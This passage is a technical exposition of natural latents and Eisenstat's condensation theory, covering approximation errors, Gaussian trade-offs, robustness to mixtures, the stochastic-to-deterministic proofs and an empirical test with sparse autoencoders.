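The two-bit message from the Telephone Theorem shows why T matters. Each step still flips the second bit with probability 0.1, but now also flips the first bit with probability one in a million. The summary is the first bit of the original message.

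| Steps between the two messages | Mediation error in bits | Redundancy error from the later message in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.99 |

After one step, the messages still share information about the second bit, which the summary omits. After a million steps, the first bit has had so many chances to flip that the later message carries almost no information about it. In between, both errors are small.

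### Pairs with no natural latent

Dependent parts have no exact natural latent if every combination of their values is possible. For the coin and a record that is wrong one time in ten, three obvious candidates have these errors, in bits:

| Summary | Mediation error | Weaker redundancy errors | Strict redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| The coin | 0 | 0 and 0.469 | 0 and 0.469 |
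| The hidden coin behind both | 0 | 0.171 and 0.171 | 0.298 and 0.298 |

The hidden coin has the lowest total under the weaker form and the highest under the strict form. None of the three comes close to satisfying both conditions.

Alfred and Jeremy point out in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that a constant or a copy of one part can serve as the summary for any pair X1, X2. A constant's only error is I(X1;X2), a copy of X1 has only the error H(X1|X2), and a copy of X2 has only the error H(X2|X1). The best summary's error is therefore at most the smallest of these three numbers, and it can be far smaller. A commenter gave the example of two strings of 2k random bits that agree in their first k bits and are otherwise independent. All three numbers are k bits, but the shared half is an exact natural latent.

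A small error in bits can also be misleading unless it is compared with the dependence that the summary is supposed to explain. Wentworth and Lorell give two single flips of a coin of unknown bias as a case with no good natural latent, because one flip gives too little information about the bias. If the bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the flips share only 0.082 bits, so a constant summary has a total error of 0.082 bits even though it explains none of the dependence.

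### What Alice can conclude about Bob

Even where a natural latent exists, Alice can draw conclusions about Bob's model only if the model contains a mediator. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* states that any variable in Bob's model that mediates between X1 and X2 encodes Alice's natural latent, possibly along with other things. But Bob may have no such variable except the observations themselves. If he predicts X2 directly from X1, then X1 is his mediator, and the theorem implies only that Alice's summary can be computed from X1, which she already knew because her summary is redundant.

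The theorem also doesn't limit how hard the translation is. If Bob stores X1 in a scrambled but reversible form, his summary is still a mediator and still determines Alice's, but finding the function that recovers hers could take more computation than anyone has.

Wentworth and Lorell offer two reasons to expect that different minds will use natural latents. A system that must predict some observations from others through a narrow channel benefits from the smallest mediator, and a system that must not depend on any single input benefits from variables it can recover from several. Both reasons bear on whether people can find their own concepts inside an AI system. But they are intuitive arguments about what such systems tend to do, and the paper does not prove them. For example, a system with spare memory can keep a full copy of X1 instead of the smallest mediator and predict X2 just as well.

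## How small the errors of an approximate natural latent can be

Dependent parts have an exact natural latent only if some combinations of their values are impossible. Wentworth and Lorell describe probabilities of zero as "extremely load-bearing" in the exact case, and real measurements rarely have such probabilities. Gaussian parts never have an exact natural latent if their correlation ρ is strictly between 0 and 1. If a summary has no redundancy error, even in the weaker form, forecasting it from X1 gives the same result as forecasting it from X2. The forecast is then both a function of X1 and a function of X2, which for such Gaussians is possible only if it is constant. The summary therefore carries no information about the parts.

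Almost every natural latent is therefore approximate. Either error can be zero by itself, since a constant has no redundancy error and Wyner's summary has no mediation error, but making both small at once is difficult.

### What the errors add up to

We can rearrange the identity that placed mutual information between the Gács–Körner and Wyner measures to give

I(X1;Λ|X2) + I(X2;Λ|X1) = I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

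The left side is the sum of the two weaker redundancy errors. The right side is the number of bits the summary holds beyond the mutual information, plus the mediation error. The mediation error is added because, if a summary holds as many bits as the parts share but leaves a tenth of a bit of their dependence unexplained, a tenth of a bit of what it holds must be something else. The identity holds for any summary of any two parts. For the hidden coin behind a coin flip and a record that is wrong one time in ten, the sum is 0.873 − 0.531 + 0 = 0.342 bits, or 0.171 bits for each part.

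If the mediation error is zero, the redundancy errors add up to at least the Wyner common information minus the mutual information. We have a formula for the Wyner common information of Gaussian pairs, but not for most other pairs.

### Two Gaussian parts

A series of essays that opens with *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) works out the exact trade-off between the errors for two Gaussian parts with correlation ρ. For these parts, the gap between the Wyner measure and the mutual information is log₂(1 + ρ). A summary that explains all the dependence can split this gap equally, so its redundancy error for each part is ½ log₂(1 + ρ), which approaches half a bit as ρ approaches 1. When ρ equals 1, the error drops to zero because the parts are identical and each determines the other.

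The errors are smaller if the summary may leave some dependence unexplained. Let r be the correlation that remains between the parts given Λ, so that the mediation error is ½ log₂(1/(1 − r²)). The smallest redundancy error per part is then

½ log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r))

A Gaussian summary Λ achieves this. Each part is Xi = √a·Λ + √(1 − a)·Ni, as in Wyner's solution, except that the two noise terms have correlation r. The parts have correlation ρ if a = (ρ − r)/(1 − r). Λ is Wyner's summary when r = 0 and carries no information about the parts when r = ρ.

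The proof that no other summary does better, Gaussian or otherwise, rests on a result by Sula and Gastpar, published in *Common Information Components Analysis* (2021). They found the fewest bits that a summary must hold about two Gaussian variables when it may leave a given amount of dependence unexplained:

½ log₂[(1 + ρ)(1 − r) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + r))]

The identity above implies that, for a fixed mediation error, the summary with the fewest bits also has the smallest total redundancy error. Substituting Sula and Gastpar's minimum gives a smallest total of log₂((1 + ρ)/(1 + r)) across the two parts, so at least one part has a redundancy error of at least half that.

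For a correlation of 0.8, where the parts share 0.737 bits, the trade-off looks like this:

| Remaining correlation r | Mediation error | Redundancy error per part | Total of all three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.424 | 0.848 |
| 0.26 | 0.050 | 0.258 | 0.566 |
| 0.44 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.476 |
| 0.50 | 0.208 | 0.132 | 0.471 |
| 0.80 | 0.737 | 0 | 0.737 |

A latent that leaves 0.05 bits of the dependence between the parts unexplained, about 7% of what they share, has redundancy errors about 40% lower than one that explains all of it.

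The third row minimizes the largest of the three errors. In general, the minimum occurs at r = ρ/(1 + ρ), where each error equals log₂(1 + ρ) − ½ log₂(1 + 2ρ). As ρ approaches 1, this error rises to 1 − ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.21 bits. If the errors must be below that level, two nearly identical Gaussian parts have no natural latent.

The errors matter less when the parts share more information. At a correlation of 0.99, a full explanation has a redundancy error of 0.496 bits per part, but the parts share 2.83 bits. At a correlation of 0.5, the error is 0.29 bits per part, which is more than the 0.21 bits they share. For any correlation up to 0.5, a constant has the smallest total error of any summary, even though it carries no information about the parts.

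### Many features at once

Two people looking at the same object may agree closely on one feature, such as its shape, and loosely on another, such as its colour. *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* covers such cases with canonical correlation analysis, which rewrites any two Gaussian vectors as a list of independent pairs of numbers, each with its own correlation. According to the paper, the best summary lowers every correlation above a common level r, the "waterline", to r and ignores the pairs already below it. The allowed mediation error determines r, because the dependence remaining across all the pairs must add up to that error.

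The trade-off for a single pair suggests why the remaining correlation is the same for every pair. When the remaining correlation is r, the summary explains 2r/(1 − r) more bits of dependence for each additional bit of redundancy error per part, whatever the original correlation was. If two pairs had different remaining correlations, one could improve the summary by explaining more of the dependence in the pair with the higher remaining correlation and less in the other pair.

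Suppose three features have correlations 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the waterline is 0.5. The best summary holds 1.33 bits about the first feature, 0.21 about the second and nothing about the third. The mediation error is 0.48 bits and the redundancy error is 0.22 bits per part.

Since correlations between observers usually weaken with distance, the author predicts that shared concepts will lose features one at a time instead of blurring. According to the formulas, features do disappear one at a time, but each one fades first. If the second correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.55 with the waterline still at 0.5, the summary's information about that feature falls from 0.21 to 0.10 bits, and it reaches zero when the correlation falls to 0.5. The introduction leaves the proofs to later essays.

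### A coin or die of unknown bias

The exact bias of a coin also has a redundancy error of about half a bit between two equal batches of flips, and no mediation error. Once the first batch is known, the second halves the variance of the estimate, which adds ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information about the bias, however large the batches are.

If the coin's bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, two batches of 1,000 flips together carry 4.88 bits about it and share 3.88 bits with each other. The difference is 1 bit, so by the identity the error is half a bit per batch. For a six-sided die, the error is about 2.5 bits per batch.

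This seems to conflict with calling the bias an approximate natural latent, but the error shrinks relative to the shared information:

| Flips per batch | Shared information in bits | Redundancy error per batch in bits | Error as a share of the shared information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.49 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 8.86 | 0.50 | 6% |

The bias is therefore an approximate natural latent in the relative sense, but the approximation improves slowly, because each doubling of the data adds only half a bit to the mutual information between the batches.

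*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* makes a more careful claim, that either of two runs of 1,000 rolls approximately determines the bias "to reasonable precision". The strict form of redundancy needs such rounding. Suppose we divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and record only the interval that contains the coin's bias. For batches of 1,000 flips, the errors in bits are approximately:

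| Number of intervals | Mediation error | Strict redundancy error per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.93 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

No row has small errors of both kinds. With 16 intervals, the three errors total about 1.56 bits, still well below the 3.88 bits that the batches share. Whether this counts as a natural latent depends on how much error one will accept.

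### Tiny mixtures

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the probabilities of X1 and X2. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which they nearly agree, but their natural latents hold substantially different information.

A channel takes a message X1 of one million random bits and outputs X2, also one million bits long. Alice is almost certain that the channel copies the message perfectly, but she assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to it being broken and outputting unrelated random bits. Bob assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel working and otherwise expects it to be broken.

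For Alice, the message itself is an excellent natural latent. Its only error is the uncertainty about X1 that remains after seeing X2, which is about a million bits times 2⁻⁵⁰, or a billionth of a bit. For Bob, a constant is an excellent natural latent, with only a mediation error of about the same size. Yet Alice's summary holds a million bits about the parts, while Bob's holds none.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions is only about 50 bits in either direction. For an n-bit channel and a probability of 2⁻ᵐ, the errors are about n/2ᵐ bits and the divergence is about m bits, but the summaries differ by n bits. We can let n grow exponentially with m and still make the errors as small as we like, so no constant multiple of the divergence bounds the difference between the summaries.

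Fifty bits are few compared with a million, but they can reverse a belief. If Bob finds that the first 100 bits of the input and output all match, the odds that the channel works go from 2⁵⁰ to 1 against to 2⁵⁰ to 1 in favour. The essay acknowledges that Alice's and Bob's distributions are intuitively very different. A different measure of closeness might exclude such cases, but the essay favours keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it fits well with the mathematics of thermodynamics.

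Several readers thought the fragility was reasonable. One compared it to a short paper reporting an experiment that decides between two theories of the brain and changes how researchers describe the whole system. Another expected such sudden changes, as in phase transitions, but hoped they would be rare. A third suggested that a realistic agent would keep separate summaries for "the channel works" and "the channel is broken", and a probability for each.

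The third suggestion works well in this example. The summary records whether the channel works and, if it does, the message. Given this summary, the parts are exactly independent for both Alice and Bob. Either part alone determines the summary except for about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ bits of uncertainty about whether the channel works, which is thousands of times smaller than the errors of the original two summaries. Alice and Bob can therefore use the same natural latent and agree on what each of its values implies about the parts, although they disagree about which values are likely.

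The essay proposes a more general remedy of building the summary by resampling each part given the others. Alice's resampled summary nearly always contains the message, and Bob's nearly always contains noise. But given a value of the summary, their forecasts for the parts differ by only about 100 bits on average. A later addition to the essay proves a bound of this kind for any two distributions. The bound contains a factor of n, the number of parts, so it is most useful for a few parts at a time.

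### Changing the weights of a mixture

A companion essay, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, starts from the question of what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same property. It takes several distributions over the same parts, such as one for each kind of object, and mixes them with adjustable weights. The same rule assigns the summary to the parts in every distribution.

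If the summary's errors are at most ε for every weighting of the distributions, they are at most ε for each distribution separately, because one possible weighting puts all the weight on that distribution. A reader illustrated this with a trading firm that averages several models of the stock market. If "market factors" are a natural latent however the firm weights its models, they are a natural latent in every model. The condition would fail if the firm included an intern's model that generates random prices.

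The essay also tries to prove a stronger theorem, which requires small errors for only one choice of weights and assumes that a slight change in the weights leaves the errors unchanged to first order. The argument is sound for redundancy, where it does not need the second assumption. The mixture's redundancy error, ε, is at least the weighted average of the errors for the separate distributions, so the error for a distribution with weight w is at most ε/w. This bound is weak when w is tiny. In Alice's case, dividing an error of a billionth of a bit by a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ gives a bound of about a million bits, and X2's redundancy error is in fact that large when the channel is broken.

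The stronger theorem is false for mediation. Suppose X1 is a fair bit, and X2 equals X1 in the first distribution and is its opposite in the second. An equal mixture of the two distributions makes X1 and X2 independent, so a constant has no errors of either kind. Changing the weights slightly leaves the mediation error at zero to first order, because zero is its minimum. But in each of the two original distributions, the constant has a mediation error of one bit. If the variables have finitely many values and the error is the same over a range of weights, then it is the same for all weights, and the theorem's conclusion does hold.

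### Random and deterministic summaries

Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent stochastic if it satisfies the weaker form of redundancy and deterministic if it satisfies the strict form. The weaker form is easier to test in data, because it only requires finding three variables each of which makes the other two independent, but the strict form supports simpler theorems. In *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) they offered a prize for a proof that whenever there is a stochastic natural latent whose three errors are at most ε, there is also a deterministic one whose errors are at most a small multiple of ε, such as 2ε or 3ε.

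In the exact case this is true, because discarding the random noise leaves a variable that each part determines. For approximate natural latents, rounding the summary, as with the coin's bias, does not always work. One of the first commenters proposed it, but another gave examples in which the summary is a single random bit, which cannot be usefully rounded.

After four months Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It had three steps:

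1. Replace the summary with a fresh draw that depends on only one of the parts. This makes one redundancy error exactly zero and was supposed to increase the other errors only slightly.
2. Improve the summary until no error can fall without another rising.
3. Merge all values of the summary that lead to the same forecast for the other part. The merged variable is deterministic.

Alfred and Jeremy found that the first step of the proof was wrong, and with Lorell's help they showed that this step can increase the errors by an arbitrarily large factor. They then searched numerically for a counterexample to the conjecture itself. In the worst case they found, the best deterministic summary had about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

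We can reproduce this ratio with a coin and a record that is wrong 11% of the time. A constant and a copy of the coin each have a total error of 0.50 bits, but a random summary can reduce the total to 0.275 bits. When the coin and the record agree, this summary takes their common value 95% of the time and the opposite value otherwise. When they disagree, it takes either value with equal probability. Its mediation error is 0.07 bits, and its weaker redundancy errors are about 0.10 bits each.

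This example also limits a method that Daniel C. suggests in *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*. If a function of the parts has the same mutual information as the random summary with X1, with X2 and with both together, then it has the same mediation error, and by the chain rule each of its strict redundancy errors equals the random summary's corresponding weaker one. But for the coin and the record, no function of the two bits can match all three values, since the smallest total error a function can achieve is 1.82 times the random summary's.

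Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, considered proving the conjecture by comparing stochastic summaries with three deterministic ones that exist for every pair, namely a constant and a copy of either part. The conjecture would follow if every stochastic summary had an error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest error among these three. This bound fails for the two strings that share their first half and are otherwise independent, because they have an exact natural latent even though the constant and both copies have large errors.

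In August 2026, Lorell's *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* announced a proof that, for any two parts with finitely many values, some deterministic summary has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Lorell produced the proof with AI language models and checked it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. He did not write it out in prose because he considered it unfit for human readers. One commenter had formally stated the conjecture before the announcement, without AI, and confirmed that the proof also establishes that version.

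Later in August, commenters reported Lean proofs that lowered the factor to 698 and then to 96. One of them also reported a proof that the factor cannot be below 1.948, and another proof that covers more than two parts, with a factor that depends on the number of parts.

A stricter version of the conjecture is false. It requires the deterministic summary to explain at least as much dependence as the stochastic one, with redundancy errors at most a fixed multiple of the original ones. A commenter posted a counterexample from the AI model Claude Opus 5. It uses a coin flip and a record of the flip that is wrong one time in ten. The stochastic summary is a copy of the flip 1% of the time and blank otherwise, so it explains 1% of the dependence, and its redundancy errors total 0.005 bits. A constant summary does not qualify because it explains nothing. Every other function of the two bits has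 redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times as much. Making the copies rarer raises this ratio without limit.

The theorem proves that a universal factor exists, but 96 is too large for most applications. A constant summary is already deterministic and has a total error of I(X1;X2), the information the parts share, so the theorem adds something only if the stochastic summary's total error is less than 1/96 of that. The exact bias of a coin has a total error of about 1 bit, and two batches of flips share 96 bits only when each contains about 2¹⁹⁴ flips. If the true factor is close to 2, as Lorell expects, the guaranteed error would be about 2 bits, and batches of about 1,200 flips would share twice that. *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents* claims that a fixed factor also exists for Gaussian parts, which the Lean proof does not cover because they take infinitely many values,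 but leaves the argument to a later essay.

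## Dividing information among many summary variables: condensation

A natural latent is a single summary for all the parts, so it cannot hold information that only some of them share. Suppose sensors 1 and 2 are by a window and also detect whether it is raining, another independent fair bit, W. Sensor 3 does not detect rain. The summary (S, T) then has a mediation error of 1 bit, because the first two readings still have W in common. Adding W to the summary removes that error but creates a redundancy error of 1 bit, because W cannot be inferred from sensor 3's reading. These three readings therefore have no exact natural latent.

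Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which he presented in 2025, uses many summaries and attaches each to a group of parts. Here (S, T) would belong to all three sensors, W to the first two, and each noise bit to one sensor.

Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the idea with an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with at least one matching tag. Only the amount of text fetched matters, and less is better. If the notebooks on fluid mechanics and population dynamics each explain differential equations, the clerk fetches that explanation twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. Moving the explanation to its own notebook, tagged with both subjects, avoids the duplication.

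Ordinary compression instead aims to make the whole record as short as possible, and a reader usually has to decompress all of it to look up one fact.

### The cost of a question

Eisenstat calls the parts X1, ..., Xn and their joint distribution a random variable model. A latent variable model adds a summary Λ_G for every non-empty group G of parts, although most of these summaries can be constants. The summaries of all the groups that contain a part must together determine that part exactly. The summaries don't have to be functions of the parts.

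To answer a question about a selection Q of parts, one reads every summary attached to a group that overlaps Q. The cost in bits is

cost(Q) = Σ H(Λ_G | the summaries of all larger groups that contain G)

where Σ adds up over the groups that overlap Q. Eisenstat's name for this is the conditioned score. He also defines a simple score, which adds up the plain entropies H(Λ_G).

The conditioned version is fairer because anyone who reads Λ_G also reads the summaries of the larger groups, and can use them to decode it. Suppose the electronics of the original three sensors are noisy only when the light is on, so that Ni is a fair bit with the light on and always 0 with it off. Ni has 0.81 bits of entropy on its own, but only 0.5 bits given S. The simple score for one sensor is 2.81 bits and the conditioned score is 2.5 bits, which equals the entropy of the reading.

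The amount one must read can never be lower than H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the selected parts, because the summaries one reads determine those parts. In a perfect condensation, this amount equals H(X_Q) for every possible Q. Demski points out that the same arrangement therefore minimizes reading no matter how often visitors ask each question.

For the original sensors, without the window, the costs in bits are:

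| Arrangement | One sensor | Two sensors | Three sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading attached to its own sensor | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| A full copy attached to all three | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (S, T) attached to all three, each Ni to its own sensor | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Entropy of the selected readings | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The third arrangement is a perfect condensation. The first row shows that one notebook per question is perfect only if visitors never ask two questions together, although a reader of Demski's review objected that it is always perfect.

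After the window W is added and attached to sensors 1 and 2, the number of bits needed still equals the entropy for all seven selections of sensors. A question about sensors 1 and 3, for example, needs 2 bits for (S, T), 1 for W and 2 for the noise, for a total of 5. If W were attached to all three sensors, a question about sensor 3 alone would need 4 bits instead of 3. Jan Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, finds the same effect in a three-word text whose words share a topic. If the topic is attached to only two of the words, every question that combines the third word with either of them counts the topic twice.

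### When no perfect condensation exists

The excess cost of a question splits into two amounts, neither of which can be negative:

cost(Q) − H(X_Q) = (dependence among the summaries that the larger groups leave unexplained) + H(summaries read | X_Q)

In a perfect condensation, both are zero for every question. Since this includes questions about a single part, each part must determine every summary attached to it. This is the strict form of redundancy, applied to each group separately.

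The coin from the discussion of sufficient statistics, whose bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, fails this requirement. If we attach the bias to all the tosses and each toss's result to itself, answering a question about one toss takes 1 + 0.722 = 1.722 bits, although a toss has only 1 bit of entropy. The excess of 0.722 bits is the uncertainty about the bias that remains after one toss. For a question about twenty tosses, the excess is only 0.006 bits, because twenty tosses nearly always reveal the bias. Without the summary, the same question would take 20 bits instead of 15.4.

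A harder case is three bits, each of which is the exclusive-or of the other two. One bit has 1 bit of entropy, and any two have 2, as do all three. We can work out how much each summary would have to add in a perfect condensation:

1. A question about all three bits costs no more than a question about two of them, so the summaries attached to single bits must be empty.
2. A question about all three costs 1 bit more than a question about one of them. The extra bit has to come from the summary attached to the other two, so each pair needs a summary of 1 bit.
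3. The three pairs then hold 3 bits, but a question about everything may cost only 2. The summary attached to all three would have to hold −1 bit.

A summary is measured by a conditional entropy, which cannot be negative, so no perfect condensation exists here. The −1 is the interaction information of the three parts, which is their redundancy minus their synergy. Demski says that some data lack even an approximately perfect condensation because their interaction information is negative.

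The same arithmetic shows that any arrangement of the three bits uses at least 1 bit more than necessary in total across the seven questions. Storing each bit separately reaches this minimum, with the whole excess on the question about all three. Attaching the first bit to parts 1 and 3 and the second to parts 2 and 3 also reaches it, and the only excess is then on the question about the third bit alone. These two equally good arrangements have nothing in common, so the data give no reason to prefer one set of summaries over another.

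### The objectivity theorem

Eisenstat's main result is that two people who condense the same data well end up with nearly the same summaries. Alice and Bob agree on the parts and on the joint distribution of the parts, but Alice has summaries Λ_G and Bob has summaries Γ_G.

If both condensations are perfect, then for every group G, Alice's summaries for G and for all larger groups containing G determine Bob's summaries for the same groups, and vice versa. The larger groups are necessary. Suppose Alice attaches the weather W to sensors 1 and 2, while Bob attaches to them a bit that records whether W equals S. Both condensations are perfect. Bob's bit alone gives no information about the weather, but together with (S, T), which he attaches to all three sensors, it determines W.

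The general theorem does not require perfection. Choose any selections of parts Q1, ..., Qk. Let Γ(j) be the summaries that Bob reads to answer a question about Qj, and let Γ(1..j) be those that he reads for every one of Q1, ..., Qj. Then for any collection L of Alice's summaries

H(L | Γ(1..k)) ≤ Σ H(L | X_Qj) + Σ I(Γ(1..j−1); Γ(j) | Γ(1..j))

where the first sum runs over all k selections and the second starts at j = 2.

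The proof reuses the inequality that a mediator determines every redundant variable:

1. Bob's summaries Γ(1) determine the parts in Q1. If those parts reveal L, then so does Γ(1). The same goes for Γ(2) and Q2.
2. Treat Γ(1) and Γ(2) as two parts, and the summaries they have in common, Γ(1..2), as the mediator. L is recoverable from both sides, so the inequality applies.
3. Repeat with Γ(1..2) and Γ(3), and so on. Each repetition adds one error of each kind.

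To compare the summaries for a group of k parts, let each selection be one part of the group. The only summaries Bob reads for every one of these questions are those attached to the whole group or a larger one. If, for every question, each person uses at most ε bits more than its entropy, Alice's uncertainty about the translation is at most (2k − 1)ε. For two parts, this is 3ε, the same bound as for two natural latents.

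The two sums set different conditions for Alice and Bob. Her summaries must be recoverable from the parts, and his must explain the dependence among the parts. Suppose Bob attaches a full copy of the readings to all three sensors. This meets his condition, so his summaries determine (S, T), but Alice's (S, T) does not determine his copy. If he attaches each reading to its own sensor, he has no shared summary. His readings then share 2 bits that no shared summary explains, and the bound correctly allows 2 bits of uncertainty about (S, T).

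### How condensation relates to natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem has the same division of roles, but for a single summary variable. The two theories are close enough that each can be used to construct the other's objects.

We can turn a natural latent Λ into a condensation by attaching Λ to all the parts and a copy of each part to that part alone. The excess cost of a question about Q is then TC(X_Q|Λ) + H(Λ|X_Q), which is at most the mediation error plus the redundancy error. If the natural latent is exact, both errors are zero and the condensation is perfect.

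In the other direction, we can start from a perfect condensation, select any of the parts, and collect the summaries attached to at least two of the selected parts. This gives (S, T, W) for sensors 1 and 2, which are by the window, and (S, T) for sensors 1 and 3. Each collection is an exact natural latent of its pair. For all three sensors, the collection is (S, T, W), which explains all the dependence and can be recovered from any two sensors, but not from sensor 3 alone. In general, the collection can be recovered from the selected parts when any one of them is left out. It can be recovered from each part alone only if no information is shared by some of the parts and missing from others.

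One condensation therefore contains many natural latents, one for each way of selecting the parts. This makes it better at describing data with several levels, such as clusters of points that form larger clusters. Agreement between exact natural latents is also a special case of agreement between perfect condensations, the case where all the shared information is in the one summary attached to everything. But condensation gives a weaker form of agreement, because two people's summaries for a group match only when combined with their summaries for larger groups. Condensation also keeps the private noise bits, which natural latents leave out.

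Demski also reports a philosophical difference: Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory suggests a universally correct way to represent the world, but Eisenstat himself expects only some common ground between agents. Demski observes that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this doubt, because it gives conditions under which one set of summaries is correct, apart from relabelling.

### Almost perfect condensation

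A perfect condensation requires every single part to reveal its summaries, which rules out the coin of unknown bias. In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a weaker standard, almost perfect condensation, with three conditions:

- The number of summaries that are not constant is limited.
- One can recover each summary, with at most ε bits of uncertainty, from any selection that includes more than m of the parts it belongs to.
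- Take any two collections of summaries, each of which includes the summaries of all larger groups. Given the summaries they have in common, the two collections share at most ε bits.

The coin meets the second condition with m = 19 and ε = 0.006. Eisenstat's own example uses many dice of unknown bias, and each observation is the sum of the rolls of two different dice. One sum reveals little about either die, but the biases can be recovered if each die contributes to enough observations and no two dice contribute to nearly the same ones.

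A low excess cost on every question implies the second and third conditions. The converse is false, because both conditions can hold while a question about a single toss still has a high excess cost. Almost perfect condensation is therefore easier to satisfy, but less closely tied to the cost of storing and retrieving information.

If the groups in both models also differ from one another by more than m parts, Eisenstat expects a one-to-one match between Alice's summaries and Bob's. He outlined this result but did not publish a full proof. The extra condition is restrictive. In a picture of a tree, for example, one summary might describe the shape of the whole tree and another the shape of a branch. To distinguish these summaries, the points outside the branch must be enough to recover the tree's shape, which is doubtful if the branch is a large part of the tree.

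A random walk shows that two people's summaries don't always match one to one. The walk is a long series of steps, each equally likely to go left or right, and the parts are the positions after each step. One person could attach the position at the halfway point to the whole walk. Given that position, the two halves are independent, and each half can be divided in the same way, and so on. Another person could instead divide the walk after 40% of the steps. Both hierarchies explain all the dependence, but no summary in one need match a summary in the other. Eisenstat suggests that a few of one person's summaries might still nearly determine each of the other's. He would like to understand such cases better, including magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, where patterns of every size occur together.

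### Programs in place of probabilities

Condensation also has an algorithmic version, in which the data are fixed strings without a probability distribution. The summaries are also strings, like the text in Demski's notebooks, and the size of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

Jeremy Gillen (2026), in *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, describes a simple form of condensation. A top program prints all the observations and can look up other strings in a list. The length needed to answer a question is the total length of what is left after deleting as many strings from the list as possible while the program still prints the relevant observations correctly.

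His example is a picture of two red squares on a black background. The list would ideally have one string for the concept of a red square and one for each particular square. Printing a single red pixel takes the top program and two of these strings, which is far more information than a pixel requires. Printing a whole square takes the same program and strings, which is close to the minimum for a square.

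The method fails on a random string in which 70% of the bits are 1. Each bit has only 0.88 bits of entropy, so a thousand of them can be compressed to about 881 bits. But if each observation has its own string, every string has at least one bit, and the total is at least 1,000. Recording the 70% in the top program doesn't reduce this total. Storing the observations in batches would allow compression, but answering a question about one observation would then require reading its whole batch.

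Demski's follow-up, *Condensation & Relevance* (2026), describes the same problem for tosses of a biased coin and proposes giving each symbol a length of log₂(1/p), where p is the symbol's probability. If a day is equally likely to be sunny, cloudy or rainy, each day's weather gets its own symbol of 1.585 bits, whereas the shortest code in ordinary binary digits has to mix several days together. Gillen attributes a similar remedy to Eisenstat, in which the top string generates a probability distribution over the others and their score depends on that distribution. Both remedies bring probabilities back into a theory meant to avoid them, and Demski is not sure how to work his out in full.

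*Condensation & Relevance* describes the goal of these theories as "local relevance", meaning that a small piece of a representation is enough to answer a typical question. For example, the minus sign is enough to tell that a number is negative, whereas no small piece of a painting is enough to tell how good the painting is. Condensation favors local relevance because it penalizes a representation for everything one has to read to answer a question.

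### A first test of the score

The theory gives a way to compare arrangements of summaries but no method for finding a good one. The number of possible groups doubles with every added part, so twenty parts have more than a million. Kirchner therefore took candidate summaries from existing methods for analysing language models and compared them using the theory's measure. One method was a sparse autoencoder, which describes a network's internal activity by a few active features out of a large set. Another was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. Random directions served as a control. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable and attached it to the positions in the text with which it had mutual information.

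On artificial data with seven hidden yes-or-no facts, each true 15% of the time, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible saving. The saving was largest when each feature was on 15% of the time, even though Kirchner had not given it that rate. The autoencoder also beat PCA on the opening words of children's stories, though by a smaller margin.

PCA scored better than the autoencoder when the shared information was which of fifty words had appeared at both the start and the end of a sequence. The choice among fifty words carries 5.64 bits. The autoencoder's best features each identified one word, and four such features together hold only about 0.56 bits. PCA's features were each on for about a fifth of the words, so four of them can hold up to 2.9 bits. A method therefore scores better when its variables have the right form for the data.

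On random passages from the web, no method saved more than about 0.1 bits compared with storing each word separately. Kirchner does not conclude that the passages lack shared concepts, because he had treated each word position as a part, and the fifth word, for example, has no fixed role in a random passage. The result might be different if the parts were phrases or clauses.

Kirchner acknowledges that none of this tests the objectivity theorem. One could test it by training two autoencoders from different random starts and checking whether the summaries that score well in one determine those in the other.

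### Is retrieval the right cost?

Demski likes the theory but doubts that it is a good model of thinking. The theory ignores how much computation is needed, so it allows a clerk to spend a million years working out an answer from a very short notebook.

He also finds the rules for retrieval artificial. The results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching every notebook with a matching tag. But two questions can always be rephrased as one longer question, and a clever clerk could use an index to decide which notebooks to fetch. If both are allowed, the most efficient solution is a separate compressed answer for every possible question, and nobody needs a shared notebook on differential equations.

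Demski suggests penalizing storage as well. If only storage matters, it is best to compress everything together, and if only retrieval matters, it is best to store each answer separately. For some balance of the two, shared summaries could be worthwhile because they save space without forcing the clerk to read everything. Nobody has yet shown whether the objectivity theorem, or anything like it, would still hold with this change.

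## Measuring mutual information in neural networks

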